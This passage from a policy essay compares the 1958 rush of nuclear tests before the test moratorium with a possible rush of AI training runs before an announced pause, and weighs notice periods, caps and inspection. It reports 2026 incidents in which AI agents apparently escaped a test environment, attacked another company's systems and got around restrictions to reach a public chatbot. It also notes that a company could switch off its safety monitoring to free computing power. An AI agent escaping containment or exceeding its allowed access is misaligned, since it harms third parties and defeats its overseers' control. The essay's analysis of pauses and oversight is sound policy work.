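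The announcement at first added only about two tests. The remaining 21 were added during September and October, as devices failed and the laboratories and the Defense Department made new proposals. The fixed date probably mattered more at this stage than the publicity, because Starbird would have had the same reason to telephone the laboratories if Eisenhower had told him the date in private.

The date did change the kinds of tests US officials chose. In the spring, those who expected a halt could still prepare large Pacific shots or, with Argus, organise an expedition to the South Atlantic. After 22 August they had ten weeks, and Eisenhower refused to allow one more large shot at Enewetak. That left small devices that crews could fire quickly in Nevada. With more notice, officials might have held fewer tests from balloons and more in tunnels, and perhaps more large ones as well.

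### Growth and missiles

The rival explanation is that testing was growing quickly anyway, because both countries were building missiles and needed new warheads for them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the surge both to the laboratories rushing devices to the test range before the halt and to the arms race reaching "full stride".

There is good evidence that the American plans were growing. In August 1957 Strauss described 25 Pacific shots, already eight more than the United States had fired in its 1956 Pacific series. The January plan for all of 1958 was about a fifth larger than the 1957 total.

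The Bethe panel also gave reasons why American missiles needed more advanced warheads than Soviet ones. The United States wanted a medium-range missile that could fly 1,500 miles, while the Soviet equivalent apparently flew about 1,000. An American submarine missile needed twice the range of a Soviet one to cover comparable territory. Soviet long-range missiles could also carry heavier warheads. American designers therefore had to get more energy from less weight, and the panel thought this would take many more tests.

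These needs explain much of Hardtack I, including most of its explosive yield. They do not explain why the Nevada programme grew from 14 tests to 37 in the last ten weeks before the halt, because the need for Polaris had not become more urgent since June. Ordinary growth in testing can account for an increase from 32 American tests in 1957 to about 40 in 1958, but the approaching halt is the more likely cause of most of the increase from 40 to 77.

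The rival explanation is stronger for the Soviet Union. The UN committee's list gives the dates of the Soviet tests in 1957, so it is possible to compare the two seasons with those of 1958:

| Season | Shots, 1957 | Shots, 1958 | Megatons, 1957 | Megatons, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 7 | 15 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| August to December | 9 | 21 | 5.1 | 12.9 |

The Soviet spring and autumn test seasons grew by about the same proportion. The number of shots slightly more than doubled in each, and the energy released rose nearly threefold in the spring and two and a half times in the autumn. Soviet crews could not have known in January that the West would offer to stop testing on 31 October, so if that date caused the autumn increase, something else must have caused a very similar increase in the spring. Soviet leaders may have been hurrying in the spring to finish before announcing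 their own halt, but steady growth explains both increases more simply.

This suggests that the deadline affected when the crews fired their shots more than how many they fired. It does not rule out a Soviet rush in late October.

Britain conducted seven nuclear tests in 1957 and five in 1958. It may have chosen some of the 1958 tests with a halt in mind, but its total that year was no larger than usual.

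### Worldwide fallout

Strontium-90 was the main long-lived danger from worldwide fallout. The body treats it much like calcium and stores it in bone, and it loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. In April 1959, the British government told Parliament that strontium-90 deserved the most immediate attention of all the materials in the debris (Hansard, *radioactive fall out*, 1959).

The UN committee gives these figures for the northern hemisphere. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels.

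| Year | Strontium-90 in the air (thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre) | Strontium-90 reaching the ground (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.23 | 17.6 (calculated) |
| 1958 | 0.48 | 23.3 |
| 1959 | 0.72 | 38.9 |
| 1960 | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| 1961 | 0.17 | 13.0 |
| 1963 | 2.17 | 97.0 |

Fallout peaked in 1959, when nobody was testing, and again at a much higher level after the tests of 1961 and 1962. Large explosions carry debris into the stratosphere, and it can take months or years to come down. The delay depends partly on where the explosion happens. Debris stays in the lower stratosphere for an average of three to 12 months near the poles and eight to 24 months near the equator, so debris from the Soviet tests in the Arctic came down faster than that from the American tests in the Pacific. The committee notes that measurements in 1959 showed debris leaving the polar stratosphere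 quickly after those Soviet tests.

Short-lived materials disappeared much sooner. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, loses half its radioactivity in eight days. The committee calculates that 961 petabecquerels of it fell on the northern hemisphere in 1958 and only 0.25 in 1959.

Strontium-90 soon appeared in food. The Federal Radiation Council's *Estimates and Evaluation of Fallout in the United States* (1963) reports it in strontium units, which measure the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. Levels in the American diet peaked at 13 to 18 units in 1959, which the council attributes to the 1958 tests, and fell to between 4 and 8 by 1961. After the next round of tests, the council expected a peak of 50 in 1963.

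The council, a government body, estimated that all tests up to the end of 1962 would give people's bones about a twentieth of the dose they received from natural sources over 70 years. It concluded that nobody needed to change their diet. Sakharov's much more alarming estimates of deaths came from adding up tiny risks over very large populations and thousands of years, so he and the council could both be right about the dose to one person.

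#### How much of it came from the rush

Only fission produces strontium-90, so fission energy is a better indicator of strontium-90 fallout than total yield. The UN committee estimates that the tests of 1958 released 26.5 megatons of fission energy, five times as much as those of 1957. Debris from about 5.9 megatons fell near the test sites or in the surrounding region, and debris from the other 20.6 megatons spread around the world.

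Hardtack II would have supplied less than 0.2 percent of the year's fission energy even if all its energy had come from fission and all its debris had escaped. These were the American tests most clearly linked to the deadline, and they were therefore a local problem for Nevada and Los Angeles that hardly affected the rest of the world.

The committee's estimates for the individual Soviet autumn tests add up to about 6.7 megatons of fission energy, nearly a third of the amount that spread worldwide. The tests would have produced about 26 petabecquerels of strontium-90. If all of it had come down in the northern hemisphere in 1959, it would have made up two thirds of that year's fallout there. These figures are rough because the committee had to assume how much of each Soviet yield came from fission, but they still show that skipping the autumn series, as Sakharov wanted, would have greatly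 reduced the 1959 peak.

### The military gain

Most judgements of what the surge achieved come from people who took part in the weapons programmes. The American judgements suggest a modest gain. Ogle thought the testers had plenty of data to study, but the two most heavily tested devices, the XW-54 and the Polaris primary, were still unfinished when the halt began.

The United States also had less to gain from a last round of tests because it was ahead. The Bethe panel thought the Soviet Union would improve faster after 1958 because it had further to go, and that the two countries would eventually become equal if testing never stopped. On this reasoning, an early halt would preserve the American lead that a rush of tests by both sides would reduce.

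The Soviet Union probably gained more from each shot. The panel had not been sure that Soviet crews would conduct the tests its forecast assumed. The crews fired a large series that autumn, and even Sakharov, who had opposed the series, thought its results were important.

The gain was still limited for both countries. The panel had pointed out that either could make up for an imperfect warhead with a better missile, such as one that could carry more weight.

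## Would an AI pause announced in advance be preceded by a rush?

AI companies could rush before a pause if they knew the start date and had the computing power to do more before it. In 1958, American testers had a known date and many small devices nearly ready. AI companies would have a similar motive, but training a large model takes far longer than conducting a nuclear test, and their chips are mostly busy already. Nobody has yet announced an AI pause that binds several companies from a future date, so the evidence has to come from limits in other fields and from the short pauses that single companies made in 2026.

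### The argument

If a government announced that nobody may train a new large AI model after a certain date, a company could still sell and study any model it had finished by then throughout the pause. A model planned for a week after that date might be delayed by months or years. The announcement would therefore make work done before the deadline worth more than the same work done after it.

A company would hurry when

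p × L > c

where p is the chance that the pause happens on time, L is what the company would lose by waiting until it ends, and c is the extra cost of doing the work early. If waiting would cost a billion dollars and the company thinks the pause 60 percent likely, it should be willing to spend up to 600 million to finish first. A pause with no fixed end makes L larger. Work that is nearly ready makes c small.

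Competition also makes L larger. A pause would roughly freeze the companies' ranking on the day it began, so if one company hurried beforehand, the others would start the pause further behind unless they hurried too. Soviet leaders reasoned similarly in 1958, when they claimed the right to match the number of Western tests.

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described this pressure in a petition for a slowdown, acknowledging that no single laboratory was in a position to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Their point was about slowing down alone, but the same pressure would exist in the weeks before a pause with a common start date.

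Unlike a nuclear test, a trained model can also help build the next one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he thinks this is the main reason AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. If a pause stopped training but let research continue, the company with the best model on the first day would also have the best AI help with its research.

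### A 90-day training run

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. Imagine a company that needs 90 days for each pretraining run. It uses half its chips for pretraining and the other half to serve customers and run experiments. The government announces a pause that requires all pretraining to stop on a set date, including unfinished runs.

If the company hurries, it can move half of the second group of chips to pretraining. This gives it 50 percent more computing power for training, so a run takes 60 days. The table shows how many runs' worth of training the company can do between the announcement and the start of the pause. In the last two columns, its stock of chips grows steadily, doubling in a year.

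| Notice | Fixed capacity, normal pace | Fixed capacity, hurrying | Growing capacity, normal pace | Growing capacity, hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Ten weeks | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| One year | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Two weeks' notice hardly matters. The company can save a run that is nearly finished, but it cannot start and complete a new one.

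Eisenhower gave ten weeks' notice. With the same notice, a company with fixed capacity, working at its normal pace, would still be 20 days from finishing a training run when the pause began, even if it started the run on the day of the announcement. With the extra chips, it would finish ten days before the pause.

With a year's notice of a pause, hurrying adds two runs if the company's computing capacity is fixed and three if it is growing. The growth isn't part of the rush, because the company would have bought those chips anyway. But a year is long enough for the company to order extra chips in response to the announcement.

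A pause reduces total training only if it prevents more training than the rush before it added. With fixed capacity, each day of rushing adds half a day's worth of normal training, so a pause announced ten weeks ahead would have to last more than five weeks to reduce the total. With a year's notice, it would have to last more than six months, or about four months if capacity kept growing, because each day of the pause would then prevent more training.

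These figures probably exaggerate the rush. Extra chips rarely speed up a run in exact proportion, and few companies could take half the chips away from their customers and experiments for a year. But companies could fit in much shorter jobs, such as reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can produce useful results without a new pretraining run.

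The rule for unfinished training runs may matter more than the length of the notice. If the pause banned only new runs, a company could start one on the last day before the pause and finish it three months later, so even two weeks' notice would leave enough time for a rush.

### What happened before other limits

Chinese technology companies stockpiled chips when they expected American export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. Only about a fifth was due for delivery that year. In October the US government published tighter rules with 30 days' notice, then told Nvidia within a week that they applied at once. The buyers had a strong motive to hurry, but they had to wait for Nvidia to deliver. Some of the orders also came from the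 general boom in AI, so the stockpiling accounted for less than the full $5 billion.

Landowners can fell trees without waiting for anyone. American law restricts logging where endangered species live, and Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, found that North Carolina landowners close to colonies of a protected woodpecker were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. These owners faced no fixed deadline, but they risked restrictions if the birds arrived on their land.

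The protection of an endangered owl near Tucson, Arizona, is closer to an announced limit, because officials published maps of the habitat they meant to protect. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that landowners developed the affected land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Most of this development was moved up from later dates, as were many of the extra tests of 1958.

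Limits announced in advance do not always cause a rush. Congress passed the US acid rain programme in 1990, but its first limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power stations began only in 1995, so owners of high-sulphur coal had five years to sell as much as they could. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, found that coal prices fell and that power stations may have burned somewhat more coal, but that the use of high-sulphur coal did not rise. They think market conditions and other regulations prevented a rise.

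The European Union's AI Act gave companies a reason to release nearly finished models before 2 August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models had to meet new requirements from that date, but they had until August 2027 for models already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late for the extension. This is only one release, and the Act mostly required documents and risk assessments. A ban on training would be a much greater burden, so the lack of a rush in 2025 is weak evidence that companies wouldn't rush before a pause.

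Two later limits on nuclear testing were also announced in advance. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. In early 1976 the United States carried out several tests above that limit, two of them on 17 March. But in 1963 neither country tested in the atmosphere during the two months or so between the signing of the ban on atmospheric tests and its entry into force. Both had recently finished very large test series.

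In these cases, people rushed when they had something ready and stood to lose a lot from the limit. A long notice period alone did not produce a rush, as the acid rain programme shows.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its training twice in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed its next pretraining run later that year.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | When | When the public learned |
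|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks from late July | August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | September to October | 25 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | 30 November |

The first pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow work on a model called Astra because of its possible hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI engineers had told a security conference the same week that they were slowing research. OpenAI gave the length of the training pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then some training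 had resumed, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

On 20 September another agent got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident and the new pause five days later (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). On 23 October the company said it had resumed training after tightening its security (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

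Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training by early September, after a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. No incident prompted its longer delay, which Amodei revealed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended (passage also in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

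Rivals therefore had no public notice before any of these three pauses began. But they learned on 30 November that Anthropic would not start its run before January, which gave them at least a month's notice of when that pause might end.

#### Did rivals speed up?

There is little sign that the leading AI companies rushed. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared them to racing drivers under a caution flag, although they had no formal agreement to slow down. In Fortune's view, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look more concerned about safety. On the day Amodei revealed Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, their own proposal to limit how far AI should surpass people.

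One report suggests otherwise. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an August article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) remarked that OpenAI's competitors were still accelerating, but gave no figures and did not claim that the pause caused this.

The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since companies do not publish their training schedules and rivals had known of Anthropic's delay for only a few days by early December. More importantly, these pauses did not bind the rivals, so they had no deadline to beat. The pauses are therefore a better test of whether a company that slows down alone loses ground than of whether a common deadline would cause a rush. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies accept they might lose ground.

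The company that pauses could also rush its own work first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose this. Liu reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI, that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence for either charge, but the Soviet Union did announce its suspension in March 1958 just after finishing a series of tests.

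### Proposals and their start dates

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. An agency needs time to hire staff and write rules, but 18 months is long enough to complete several training runs and build new data centres. In the example above, a company with fixed capacity could complete about six runs at its normal pace and three more by hurrying. The incentive to hurry would be weaker than before a pause, because the bill would not automatically ban training when the 18 months ended. The strength of that incentive would depend on how strict companies expected the limits to be.

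One of Amodei's proposals for legislation would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This kind of limit should cause less of a rush, because the wait starts again with each model. A company could hurry to finish a model before the law took effect, but after that it would have no fixed date to beat.

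He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training through a well-defined administrative process. Such a process would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but a company that knew officials were reviewing its next training run might try to finish it before they decided. Officials could prevent this by ordering a temporary stop during the review.

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to reach an international agreement. Pausing first would keep the talks from serving as a long warning. Lifland recognises that the country that stopped first would be taking a risk. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race on, he would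 resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Treaty negotiators can also restrict what countries do between signing and entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. A rush of training might break that rule, but the countries could still be arguing about whether it did after the rush was over. Negotiators would do better to write a specific limit on training into the treaty.

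### Where the comparison with 1958 breaks down

#### Training is hard to see

In 1958 each side could detect most of the other's tests. A country might notice a rival building a large data centre, but it can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a model, or which one.

If companies could not see each other hurrying, the rush could be smaller, because they would not respond to each other, or larger, because each might assume the worst. Secrecy would more clearly weaken compliance. Starbird cancelled the Adams test because of how other countries would judge it. A company that let a training run continue a few days past the date would have much less reason to worry about being noticed.

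Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees. They could check when a run started and how many chips it used. He considers verification a serious challenge for agreements with authoritarian governments.

#### The chips are already in use

AI companies have few idle chips, so to speed up a training run before a pause they would have to take capacity from paying customers or from research. Liu cites reports that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and still lost $12.3 billion from its operations, while investors asked for faster growth. Such a company could not easily turn customers away for ten weeks.

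A company in a hurry might find it easier to take computing power from safety work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a company could free up that computing power by switching the monitoring off. It could also shorten the testing of a finished model, much as the AEC gave up some of its plans to fire underground in October 1958. Even a small rush could do a lot of harm if companies cut safety work to speed up.

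#### Research continues during a pause

Lifland's group estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, researchers would make up more than 90% of the delay by other means.

The estimate weakens both the case for this kind of pause and the case for rushing before it. A company that would lose only a few days of progress has little reason to spend heavily to avoid the loss. A pause that also stopped research would set the company back much further and give it a much stronger reason to hurry. So if no rush precedes a weak pause, lawmakers can't assume that none would precede a strict one.

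AI researchers could also save up new training methods during a temporary pause, as the Bethe panel expected weapons designers to do with new designs. When the pause ended, they might start larger and better training runs than they could have before it, so a rush could follow a known end date too.

### The case for giving notice

Governments need time to agree. If Eisenhower had stopped American tests at once on 22 August and demanded that others do the same, Britain would have had to break off a test series that began that day. An AI pause among several countries would raise the same problem, because some company would always be in the middle of a training run.

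AI companies within one country also need help, because some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support, as Amodei notes. If that support requires a law, the months of public debate before it passes give everyone affected some warning.

Advance notice also lets people finish work in an orderly way. A company that must abandon a 90-day run on day 80 wastes most of the large sum it spent, and may therefore fight the pause harder. Moving work to safer systems also takes time. After the July incident, OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, but then had to check each type of work separately, and many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August. Inspectors would need time to set up before they could verify anything.

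Sudden limits can be costly even when they work. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Buyers could not stockpile any more of the chips, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supplies it had already ordered.

### How to prevent the rush

The simplest remedy is to make the pause start when it is announced. This would work best within one country, where the government can prepare in private. An immediate start would hide the exact date, but anyone who expects a pause can still prepare for it. American officials were already adding tests in the spring of 1958 because they expected a halt. AI companies have had similar hints. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow down, and he publicly supported "pacing" AI development in September, as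 Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported.

A backdated cut-off would allow more time for debate. Lawmakers could announce on the first day of debate that the final rules will cover every run started after that day, even if the law passes six months later. A company could still start a run in the meantime, but it would risk having to stop it or lock the finished model away. Governments often close tax loopholes this way. The method requires reliable records of when each run began, and companies might relabel a new run as part of an old one.

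The third remedy is to limit what companies may do during the notice period. Eisenhower's offer had no such limit. An AI agreement could cap each company's training at its average over the previous three months and forbid companies to take chips from safety testing. In the worked example, this would remove the extra run that ten weeks' notice made possible, while letting the company finish most of what it had planned. Negotiators would have to choose a past period for the average, since companies that saw the cap coming could otherwise train more beforehand to raise it.

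A cap would also need inspectors from the first day of the notice period. If they are not ready by then, a short notice period is safer than a long one with a cap nobody can check.
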